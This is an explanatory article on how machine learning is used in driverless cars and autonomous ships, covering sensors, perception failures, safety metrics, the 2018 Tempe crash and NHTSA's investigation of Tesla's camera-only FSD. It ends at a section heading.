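# Machine learning in driverless cars and autonomous ships: what it can do, where it fails, and how its safety is assured

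## What driverless cars and autonomous ships do, and where machine learning enters

A driverless car is a road vehicle that can complete journeys without a human driver. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving. An autonomous ship can operate, to varying degrees, without human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls it a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). Both use machine learning, in which engineers produce a program by fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Learned models handle much of the object recognition in camera images. In cars, they also forecast what other road users will do and increasingly help to select the vehicle's path. Hand-written code handles most of the other tasks, particularly on ships.

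Driverless cars and autonomous ships share a basic design. Software estimates what is around the vehicle, forecasts how the scene will change, selects a motion and sends commands to the brakes and steering or to the engine and rudder. It repeats this cycle with new sensor data. Cars and ships differ most in timescale, since a car can stop in a few seconds, while a large ship may need twenty minutes.

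### One pass through the loop

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, describe the usual arrangement for driverless cars as a chain of sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation, which is the physical movement of brakes and steering. One of their examples can illustrate a single pass through this chain. A car drives down a city street with a school on the right and a school bus waiting on the left. Lessons have just ended.

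A driverless car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) take raw measurements of its surroundings, and other instruments measure its speed and position. This stage relies mostly on physics and conventional signal processing. A ship has radar and often cameras, and it also receives radio broadcasts from other vessels giving their identity, position, course and speed.

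Machine learning has advanced furthest in perception, the step that turns sensor data into an estimate of what is where and how it is moving. A neural network, a model with millions of adjustable numbers, takes in images and laser returns and outputs a list of objects, such as a bus, a parked car or a pedestrian, each with a position and a confidence score. A conventional filter commonly joins detections from successive moments into tracks, which give each object a speed and a direction. The software uses all this to build a map of occupied and free space.

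Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes that look much alike on a map of free space. On a motorway, the right lane has a queue and the lane next to it is open. On a street by a school, the lane ahead is empty. The car can simply use the free space on the motorway, but by the school, children may step out from between parked vehicles, and even the legal speed may be too fast. Telling these scenes apart requires some understanding of what they mean, including whether it is a holiday, and Ullrich and colleagues judge that human drivers are still better at this.

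The next step is to predict what other road users will do. Most current prediction models are learned, and they output several possible futures with a probability for each, such as a child waiting or running. Many forecast all the road users jointly, because each reacts to the others. Road users also react to the car itself. A forecast that takes the car's own plan as given tends to produce pushy driving, because the predicted road users make way for the car, while one that leaves the plan out produces more cautious driving, sometimes to the point of passivity. At sea, the standard calculation is simpler and needs no trained model. It extends each vessel's present course and speed in a straight line to work out how close the two will pass and when, but the result is wrong as soon as the other vessel turns.

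Planning selects the car's own motion. A common method generates many candidate paths, discards those that break a hard limit such as the edge of the road, and scores the rest for collision risk, compliance with traffic law and comfort. Programmers write the limits, but learned models increasingly supply the candidates or the scores, partly because fixed "if this, then that" rules handle the variety of real streets poorly. Outside a school, a good planner slows the car before any child has moved. A ship's planner must follow the COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which specify, among other things, which of two vessels must give way.

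Control turns the chosen path into a steering angle and a brake pressure, then compares the car's actual motion with the planned motion and corrects any difference. Engineers usually program this from the equations of motion, and Ullrich and colleagues consider path tracking one of the more settled parts of the chain. A ship's autopilot does the same job with a rudder, correcting for wind and current. In a car, the whole chain runs many times a second.

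### Modules or a single network

The chain above is a modular design, made up of separate programs with fixed interfaces between them. This helps with safety work because engineers can check each module against its own specification, and can replace one without checking the whole system again. The weakness is that information can be lost at the interfaces. If the perception module passes on only a box labelled "pedestrian", the planner cannot use the fact that the pedestrian is a child looking at a friend across the road.

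An end-to-end design replaces most of the chain with one network that turns sensor data into a path, or even into steering and brake commands. Developers train it as a whole, typically on recordings of human driving, so it can retain any cue that improves the result. However, there may be no list of detected objects to inspect. If the car brakes late for a child, engineers cannot easily tell whether the network failed to detect the child or wrongly predicted what the child would do. Ullrich and colleagues consider the usual concerns about safety and explainability more serious in these designs for that reason. As a compromise, a developer can train several stages together and still have the network output detected objects and forecasts at intermediate stages.

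Modular systems are becoming more entangled, which makes the contrast less sharp. Newer designs let prediction influence perception, and let planning and prediction influence each other. Suppose the planner chooses a path that assumes a cyclist will yield, and the predictor, given that path, forecasts that the cyclist will yield. Each module's output is permissible, but the reasoning is circular. Ullrich and colleagues therefore expect module-by-module checking to reach its limits as these links multiply. They also state that any learned component controlling a vehicle without a human backup must either never err or have something else catch its errors and intervene in time. Error-free operation is out of reach, so nearly all the engineering goes into catching errors and intervening.

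### Training, and what a test score means

To train a detector, developers collect images, have people mark the objects in them, and run a procedure that adjusts the network's numbers step by step to reduce its average error on the examples. Prediction models need less manual labelling, because a recording of traffic already contains what each road user did next. Developers then measure the trained model's performance on a test set, which is made up of examples they kept out of training. A good score is evidence that the model has learned something general and not just memorised its training examples.

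The test score estimates performance on new data only if the new data resemble the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, as when a detector trained on images of Californian streets is used in London rain, or one trained on images of Norwegian ferries has to detect wooden fishing boats. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike anything in the training data, and the measured accuracy is a poor guide to how the model will perform on it.

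The average can also hide failures in rare cases. If one test image in 10,000 shows a person lying in the road, a detector that misses every such person can still score 99.99 percent.

Rare cases are situations that are individually too uncommon for training or testing to cover well, but together frequent enough to matter. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and each occurs once in 100 million km. Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, drove about 34 million km in the third quarter of 2026, according to 杨's news article on Baidu's results, *百度Q3财报* (2026). Over that distance, the fleet would meet odd situations about 3,400 times, but any particular kind would probably not appear at all. More driving helps only slowly, and developers cannot list the missing situations in advance.

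One response is to restrict where the system operates. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system or function is designed to work, such as area, weather and traffic. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* calls it the "when and where" of a feature. For a whole ship, the IMO uses the term "operational envelope", which covers the vessel's capabilities and limits, including the ODDs of its separate systems. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, confines its service to mapped-out areas, such as 50 square miles (130 km²) of Nashville, and expands them in stages. Its cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel, then empty or with employees as passengers, and finally with the public. In Dallas, the company described driverless freeway tests as the last step before offering freeway rides.

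Defining an ODD does not exclude every hard case. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, as Nusca reports in *What California regulators want from Waymo* (2026). Several of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Freeways were inside the ODD, and a lane closure did not take them out of it. Waymo had already paused and made corrective changes after similar incidents in May, but according to the department, its cars kept entering construction zones. The changes evidently did not cover all the cases that occurred. Waymo responded by shrinking the ODD. It stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets and continued to operate on surface streets.

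### Levels for cars, modes for ships

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 a feature handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, for instance in a motorway traffic jam, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take control at any time. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged, and is called an automated driving system (ADS). *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, stresses this division between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 3 system may still prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, doesn't need anyone to take over within its operational design domain (ODD), and a Level 5 system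 could drive wherever a human can.

Newly Possible points out that the levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. If a car has a Level 3 feature that works only on motorways, the driver must still drive it in a village.

Ship operation is usually divided into crewed, remote and autonomous. In crewed operation, officers on the bridge navigate, often with software that detects, warns or suggests a course. In remote operation, people in a remote operations centre, ashore or elsewhere, control or supervise some or all of the ship's functions over a data link, with or without a crew on board. In autonomous operation, the ship's own system makes and carries out the navigational decisions while people monitor it or stand by. A single voyage can include all three. For example, a crew may navigate in the harbour and the autonomous system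 in open water.

### Stopping a car and stopping a ship

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) stops in about 21 m and 2.5 seconds if its brakes engage half a second after a child steps out and it then slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It covers 7 m during the delay and 14 m while braking. At 100 km/h, with the same delay and braking, it stops in 69 m and 4.5 seconds.

The IMO's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability* set limits that new ships of 100 m and over should meet. With its engine at full astern, a ship should stop within 15 of its own lengths, which is 4.5 km for a 300 m ship. National authorities may raise the limit for ships of very large displacement to as much as 20 lengths, or 6 km for a 300 m ship. These limits apply to trials in deep water and calm weather, at full load.

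A worked example in the IMO's *Explanatory Notes to the Standards for Ship Manoeuvrability* (2002) shows where the distance comes from. The stopping distance in ship lengths is S = A ln(1 + B) + C. A reflects the ship's mass relative to its hull's drag, and B is the initial drag divided by the propeller's backward thrust. C is half the distance, in ship lengths, that the ship covers while the engine reverses. For a 300 m steam-turbine tanker that is travelling at 15 knots (7.7 m/s) and takes a minute to build up backward thrust, A is 16, B is 1.5 and C is 0.8, which gives 15.5 lengths, or about 4.6 km. The same model gives a stopping time of a little over 20 minutes. This is close to a worst case, since steam turbines are weak in reverse. With a typical diesel value of 0.8 for B, the same hull stops in about 10 lengths.

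Turning takes less room. The IMO standards allow a ship under full rudder to advance 4.5 lengths along its old course by the time it has turned 90 degrees, which is 1,350 m for the 300 m ship. But with a moderate 10 degrees of rudder, it may travel 750 m before its heading has changed by 10 degrees, which takes more than a minute and a half at 15 knots.

So a car must react fast, while a ship must judge early. During an extra half second of delay the car travels 7 m, which can be the whole safety margin. There is no time to consult anyone, so perception and braking have to work on board without help. The tanker travels only 4 m in that half second, so its software can compute for longer or ask a person ashore, but it has to be right at long range. Two such ships that approach head-on at 15 knots each and detect one another at 10 km have just under 11 minutes before they meet, about half the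 time either would need to stop. They have to turn early instead, based on what radar and cameras show about a vessel that is still a small mark on the image. Small craft are far more agile, so their problem lies somewhere between the car's and the tanker's.

### In service in late 2026

Driverless taxis are a commercial business. Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). It has roughly 4,000 cars, according to the news site Semafor, cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The company says it provides more than half a million rides a week and has fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator, show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, although the cars drove nearly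 half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October and had completed more than 390 million km of automated driving, 杨 reports. It sells driverless rides in Dubai and is still testing in London.

Nothing at sea compares with this. The vessels that run with nobody on board are mostly small craft for surveying and naval work. On larger ships, autonomy is limited to trials and to navigation aids that detect and advise while an officer decides. Learned perception at sea is therefore mostly used like traffic-sign recognition in an ordinary car, where the driver reads the result and remains responsible. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) describes the industry's shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is a vice president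 of ABS, a classification society, which sets technical rules for ships and surveys ships against them. He recommends starting with decision support and adding autonomy as experience grows, which fits the non-mandatory code for autonomous ships that the IMO adopted in May 2026. He also notes that the industry has no common benchmark for autonomous navigation systems, which makes progress at sea hard to measure.

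## How a driverless car perceives the road, and how perception fails

Most driverless cars perceive the road with cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla relies on cameras alone, and engineers and regulators disagree about whether that is enough. The answer depends largely on whether an error in one image tends to recur in the next, and whether different sensors tend to make errors at the same time.

### What each sensor measures

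A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. It gives the finest detail of the three, and only a camera can read a traffic light or a painted sign. A camera doesn't measure distance directly, so software has to infer it from cues such as the apparent size of a familiar object or the difference between two cameras' views. Darkness leaves too little light for a clear image. A low sun can saturate part of the image and hide whatever is there. Fog lowers the contrast, and a drop of water on the lens distorts the image.

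Lidar measures distance directly, by day or night, by timing the echoes of its laser pulses. An echo from an object 100 m away returns after 0.67 microseconds. The echoes form a three-dimensional cloud of points, which thins out with range. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they land 35 cm apart at 100 m, and a pedestrian there may return fewer than ten points. *AD$^2$* (2026) notes that lidar also detects dark and mirror-like objects poorly. Dark surfaces absorb the pulse, and mirror-like ones deflect it. Raindrops and fog scatter the light, which weakens real echoes and creates false ones close to the car.

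Radar does the same with radio waves, typically at about 77 GHz. It also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, from the change in the echo's frequency. It works in darkness, and fog degrades it little. Its angular resolution is coarse, so the echo of a pedestrian beside a parked van can merge with the van's. Metal reflects radar strongly, while wood is almost transparent to it. Bridges, guard rails and drain covers also return echoes, known as clutter. Software can often pick out a moving car from the clutter by its speed, but a person crossing at a right angle to the beam is harder to pick out because they have almost no speed along it. Other vehicles' lidars and radars can also add false signals, which *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists as a fault.

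*Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) and *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) both rate radar highest in bad weather and cameras poor, but they differ on lidar. The first rates lidar medium in rain and poor in fog, while the second rates it poor in bad weather generally.

### From raw data to tracked objects

The software first has to convert all the measurements to one coordinate system and one moment in time. If a camera points one degree away from where the software assumes, an object 50 m ahead appears almost 0.9 m to the side of its lidar points. If one sensor's clock is off by 50 milliseconds, a car moving at 20 m/s appears a metre from its true position. Engineers calibrate the sensors against each other to prevent these errors, and have to recalibrate them whenever a sensor's specification changes. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 specialists for *Requirements Debt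 in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* and concluded that postponing recalibration makes the whole perception system less reliable.

A detection network then processes the data. In a network for camera images, the early layers pick out edges and textures, and later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a wheel or a leg. The network outputs the coordinates of a box at each of thousands of positions, along with a score for every class, such as car, pedestrian or bicycle. The software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold, and where several boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the highest score. Networks for lidar work similarly, but usually sort the points into a grid seen from above and output three-dimensional boxes.

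Fusion combines data from different sensors, either before or after detection. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the lists of objects. This is easy to check, but it can lose weak evidence. A faint camera detection and a faint radar echo from the same spot may each fall below the threshold, although together they would be convincing. A joint network keeps such evidence by combining the sensor data earlier, but one corrupted input can then spoil the result for all the sensors while the output still looks plausible. In *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a systematic review of 65 studies, Viktor (2026) concludes that no level of fusion is safe in itself.

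Finally, a tracker predicts where each known object should be now, matches the new detections to those predictions and corrects its estimates. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which computes

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction).

K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction. If the tracker predicts that a pedestrian is 3.0 m from the kerb, the detector reports 3.4 m and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 3.2 m. A similar correction updates the pedestrian's speed. Trackers usually wait for several matching detections before they confirm a new object, and they keep an existing one for a short time if detections stop. The speed estimate depends on an object's past detections, so a tracker that loses them may still have the object's position but has no estimate of its motion.

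### The Tempe crash

This kind of loss contributed to the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. An automated test car, a Volvo that Uber had modified, hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its system reported no sensor failures. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB, reconstructed what the software had made of her:

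| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
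| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the object's tracking history and predicted a path from a typical goal for the new class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. So it treated a woman walking steadily across the road sometimes as a stationary object and sometimes as traffic in the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even that label would have helped only if it had lasted, because the software gave pedestrians away from crosswalks no goal and could predict a crossing only from their observed motion.

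The car was travelling at about 71 km/h and was roughly 50 m from the woman 2.6 seconds before impact. With a half-second delay and hard braking at 7 m/s², it could have stopped in 38 m. By the time the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a feature Uber had added because it feared false alarms. After that the car braked only gently, because Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when doing so would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when it cannot avoid the collision.

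### Why a good detection score is not a safety figure

The car's sensors had detected the woman more than five seconds before impact, so a score based only on detections would have missed most of what went wrong. The usual scores also measure whether objects are classified correctly, but they have other gaps.

The basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the box a network outputs with the box a human annotator drew. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1. Many tests accept an IoU of 0.5 as a match. A network's box that has the right size but sits a third of its width to one side gets this score, because the shared area is two thirds of a box and the total is four thirds.

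Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, and a detector outputs 1,100 pedestrian boxes, of which 950 match a pedestrian. Its precision is 950/1,100, or 86%, and its recall is 950/1,000, or 95%. Raising the confidence threshold removes many false boxes but also some true ones, so precision tends to rise as recall falls. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for each class as the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes, and some benchmarks also average it over several IoU thresholds.

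Researchers use mean average precision (mAP) to compare detectors, and it works well for that, but it gives a missed child 15 m ahead the same weight as a missed pedestrian on the far pavement. A detector with an average precision of 0.8 for cars and 0.6 for pedestrians gets the same mAP as one with 0.7 for both. The score also covers every confidence threshold, whereas a car on the road uses only one. Viktor adds that accuracy on clean, well-synchronised benchmark data does not show how confident a network remains when dirt blocks a lens or a sensor drops frames.

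The most serious gap is that these scores measure detection in individual frames (single images or lidar scans), while a crash depends on a whole encounter. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car has ten frames in which to react. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is so small that it would never happen in the lifetime of any fleet. But suppose instead that the detector never misses in 99% of encounters, and misses every frame in the other 1%, where the pedestrian wears dark clothes against a dark hedge. The miss rate per frame is still 1%, but the probability of missing all ten is now 10⁻². In a million encounters, the car would fail to detect 10,000 people.

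Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes, but even imperfect correlation greatly raises the chance of missing a person in every frame. If the detector misses 90% of frames in the hard encounters, each independently, it misses all ten frames in about one in 290 of all encounters. Successive frames show the same person in nearly the same light, so the misses are unlikely to be independent. To get a figure relevant to safety, developers have to score whole encounters and examine the hard ones separately.

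The same reasoning applies to adding sensors. A camera and a lidar that each miss 1% of pedestrians will both miss one pedestrian in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but one in 100 if they miss the same people.

### Bad weather

Weather can make sensors fail together, because fog and heavy rain degrade both cameras and lidar. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) report the most careful recent measurements in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*. They aimed several radars, lidars and cameras at fixed targets up to 250 m away on an open site in England. The equipment ran day and night from January 2022 to March 2024, next to an unusually dense set of weather instruments. Visibility was below 1,000 m for a total of 206 hours.

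Their analysis compares a dry, overcast day with a day that had two spells of rain and a day that had fog. In several cases, performance worsened as the rain got heavier or visibility dropped. The uncertainties were large, though, partly because water on the sensor's window and on the target also changed the readings. Smith and colleagues therefore find it problematic to name a severity at which a sensor becomes untrustworthy. This complicates setting the weather limits of an ODD, because anyone who sets a limit such as "no driving in rain above 10 mm an hour" assumes that such a point exists. The test site was also stationary, so the results don't include the effect of spray from a lorry in front.

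*Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites controlled experiments in which very heavy rain (45 mm an hour) cut the distance at which lidar recognised objects by about 30% and the number of usable points by 45%. In fog with 50 m visibility, lidar returned no points beyond 20 m. A car at 50 km/h needs about 21 m to stop on a dry road. If it depended on lidar alone in that fog, it would still be doing about 11 km/h when it reached a person standing in its path. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* puts lidar's chance of detecting distant objects in heavy rain below 50% and reports that intense rain produces false radar echoes at short range.

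These figures do not transfer easily from one test to another. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that light rain of 2 mm an hour can reduce lidar's range from 2 km to 1.2 km, a 40% loss, compared with 30% in the cloudburst. This is probably because one figure describes how far the laser signal carries and the other how far away a lidar can recognise a target.

A poor measurement does less harm if the car allows for it. Smith and colleagues give the example of heavy rain cutting a camera's range from 100 m to 20 m. Unless the software detects the change, it will treat the road beyond 20 m as empty.

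Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested one way to allow for such errors. They simulated a camera-based cruise control in various weather and road conditions and collected 45 scenarios in which perception errors led to a safety violation, such as getting too close to the car ahead. They then added a second model, which estimated the range of true situations that could have produced each camera reading, and had the car act on the riskiest of them. This prevented the violation in 33 of the 45 scenarios and made journeys 2.8% longer on average. Because the test used only scenarios that had already failed, the result does not show how often the system fails overall. The 12 remaining failures occurred where the second model, which had also learned from data, estimated a range that did not fully cover the camera's actual errors.

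### Unfamiliar objects and deliberate tampering

A detector can only assign objects to the classes it was trained on. A sofa on the motorway may match none of them, so the network may give it a low score and discard it, or label it as something else with a high score. Lidar helps because it can measure the space an object occupies without identifying it, provided the object returns enough points. The software still needs a rule for objects it cannot classify, and the Tempe crash shows how important that rule is.

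Distribution shift affects familiar objects too. Smith and colleagues point out that public driving datasets rarely include proper weather measurements. A developer might therefore not know that the heaviest rain in a training set was 50 mm an hour, even though the cars operate in a region where rain regularly exceeds 100 mm an hour. Changing the hardware can have a similar effect, and according to Viktor, a detector trained on one lidar's beam pattern may not work with a lower-resolution lidar. Developers have methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs, but these also have limits.

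People can also create unfamiliar inputs on purpose. In a physical adversarial attack, someone alters a real object so that a network misclassifies it. The attacker computes a pattern by repeatedly adjusting it to increase the network's error over many viewing angles and distances, and then prints it. In 2018, researchers put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a network classified it as a speed limit sign in most of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. That network only classified pictures of signs, whereas a complete driverless car may also have the stop sign on its map, so the result does not mean that the car would drive through. But the stickers stay on the sign from frame to frame, so the errors are highly correlated and averaging over time does not remove them.

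A printed pattern does not change the shape that lidar and radar detect, so these sensors can help detect a pedestrian or vehicle that the pattern hides from cameras, but they cannot be used to read signs.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla removed the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and the short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 feature, now uses only cameras. Waymo's driverless taxis carry cameras, lidar and radar so that each can compensate where the others are weak.

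Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that conflicting sensors confuse the system and that this is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor, according to a Chinese news summary by 试驾备忘录 (2026), *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*. Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, but dropped it on the grounds that it added more noise than useful signal.

If radar reports an obstacle under a bridge and the camera shows an open road, the software must either brake, perhaps unnecessarily, or ignore a sensor that may be right. Uber tried to deal with false alarms of this general kind by suppressing braking for one second. However, a disagreement between sensors also warns that one of them may have failed. When glare or fog degrades all the forward cameras together, a camera-only system has to detect the problem from those images alone.

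Tesla's other main argument is the amount of driving data it has. It has said that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange situation, however rare. At that rate the fleet covers 100 million km in just over seven hours, so it would meet a situation that arises once in 100 million km about three times a day. This is a real advantage in training for rare cases, but no amount of training data can restore detail that the camera never captured.

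Using several types of sensor has limits too; the Uber car had all three. Viktor warns that different sensors are not automatically backups for one another. They may share a computer, a power supply or a calibration error, or the software may rely so heavily on one that the others cannot take over.

Part of the dispute is about the quality and price of the hardware. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Electrek, says Musk privately conceded that high-resolution radar plus cameras would beat cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. High-resolution radars are now common. Lidar has also become much cheaper, and 试驾备忘录 reports that Chinese carmakers now fit it to models costing around 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

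The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how FSD copes with reduced visibility. The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the regulator closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

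The alleged defect is in FSD's ability to recognise when its cameras are working poorly and to warn the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In crashes identified during the review, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an improved warning system in June 2024, and by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company has also announced camera processing that it says eliminates the effect of glare, but in March NHTSA did not yet know which cars had it.

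Nine crashes in a fleet of this size are little evidence of how FSD compares with human drivers in the same fog. NHTSA also suspects that there were more, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search. The crashes do show that the cameras failed in conditions where the physics makes failure likely, and that the software did not detect the problem in time. They do not show whether radar would have prevented the crashes.

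In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for more direct evidence. It wants the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and any test results from before and after the switch to cameras alone. It also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not disclose what the document contains. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and press coverage on 5 December still treated the investigation as open.

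## How a ship perceives the sea, and how perception fails

A ship may need to detect other vessels 10 or 20 km away, far beyond the reach of a car's lidar. It does this mainly with radar and with radio reports from the other vessels, neither of which needs machine learning. Both work well for detecting large ships, but many small craft return a weak radar echo and send no reports, so a person on the bridge or a camera system that uses machine learning has to find them.

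### Radar

Marine radar sends out radio pulses from a rotating antenna and measures the direction and delay of the echoes. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two frequency bands that ships use. S-band radar (2–4 GHz) works better in bad weather, while X-band radar (8–12 GHz) resolves smaller targets. Even X-band radar has an angular resolution of only 0.5 to 1 degree, so two boats side by side at 10 km merge into one echo if they are less than about 90 to 175 m apart.

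A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a target has to reflect 16 times as strongly to show up at twice the range. Steel ships reflect well, but *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) warns that radar may miss wooden boats and floating debris. When there is no clutter, the IMO's performance standard requires radar to detect a ship of over 5,000 gross tonnage at 20.4 km, but a 10 m boat without a radar reflector at only 6.3 km (Jokela and Kauvo, *Electronic Lookout Technical Requirements*, 2023).

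Kayaks are even harder to detect. In 2005, sea kayak guides and the US Coast Guard ran three trials off Maine, in varied weather, with three radar platforms and a dozen types of reflector. According to the University of Maine's *Sea Kayak Visibility Studied*, a kayak a mile away rarely appeared on radar, with or without a reflector, though a reflector helped at closer range. A ship at 15 knots covers a nautical mile in four minutes. In a more recent trial by the manufacturer Navtech Radar, a high-resolution radar detected a kayaker at about 250 m, which a ship at that speed covers in 32 seconds.

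Waves also return radar echoes, known as sea clutter. The radar maker JRC warns in a manual that in large waves, a small boat with a weak echo is hard to tell from the clutter. The operator can turn up a filter to suppress the clutter, but this may also remove the boat's echo.

### AIS, satellite positions and charts

The automatic identification system (AIS) is a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, size, position, course and speed. Bad weather hardly affects it, and it can reveal a ship that a headland hides from radar. But it depends entirely on the other vessel transmitting accurate data. Liu and colleagues list switched-off transponders and false signals among its weaknesses, and *Role and Integration of Image Processing Systems in Maritime Target Tracking* (2022) notes that small boats typically carry no AIS at all. False messages are also hard to recognise, because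 a missing radar echo at the reported position may only mean that the boat reflects radar poorly.

AIS and the electronic chart both rely on satellite positioning. Satellite signals are very weak when they reach a ship, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them and make the receiver calculate a wrong position (spoofing). Jamming is usually easy to notice because the receiver loses its position. Spoofing can be worse because the ship may keep plotting a plausible but false position on its chart and broadcasting it over AIS to everyone nearby. Radar distances to other ships remain correct because radar measures them from the ship.

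Near land, a ship can check its position by comparing radar echoes with a map. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026) describes earlier work that used such comparisons to limit the error in dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. Cameras could provide another check, though so far only a rough one. *5th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Nallaguntla and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which programs reconstructed a boat's path from video. The best eligible entry had a mean drift of 9.15% over 20 clips, compared with 28.02% for a reference method that ignored the images and assumed a constant velocity. The scoring first shifted, rotated and scaled each path to fit the true one, so the drift would be larger on a ship with no other source of position.

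Charts show depths, coastlines and the assigned positions of buoys. They don't show traffic, or a container that fell overboard last night.

### Cameras, lidar and microphones

Cameras can show what kind of object lies ahead, including objects that radar misses. Blanke, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic Outlook*, compared several types of camera from Danish ferries. An hour after sunset, thermal cameras clearly showed two crossing vessels, but in the colour image the lights of one, a cargo ship, were hard to tell from lights on the shore. Thermal images don't show the red and green of navigation lights, which tell an officer which side of a ship is facing them. A ship therefore needs both thermal and colour cameras at night, though heavy rain degrades the images from both.

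Lidar is of limited use at sea. *NavEYE* (2026) gives its usual effective range as 100 to 200 m, and *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging* explains that eye safety limits the power of the laser. Lidar is more useful in harbour. In a trial at a marina in Cyprus, described in *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection* (2026), lidar located an inflatable boat most accurately at close range, and a camera located it when it was too far away for lidar.

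Microphones could pick up the sound signals that ships give in fog. But wind and engine noise can mask a distant whistle, and a single ordinary microphone cannot be used to tell which direction a sound comes from.

### When an extra sensor makes tracking worse

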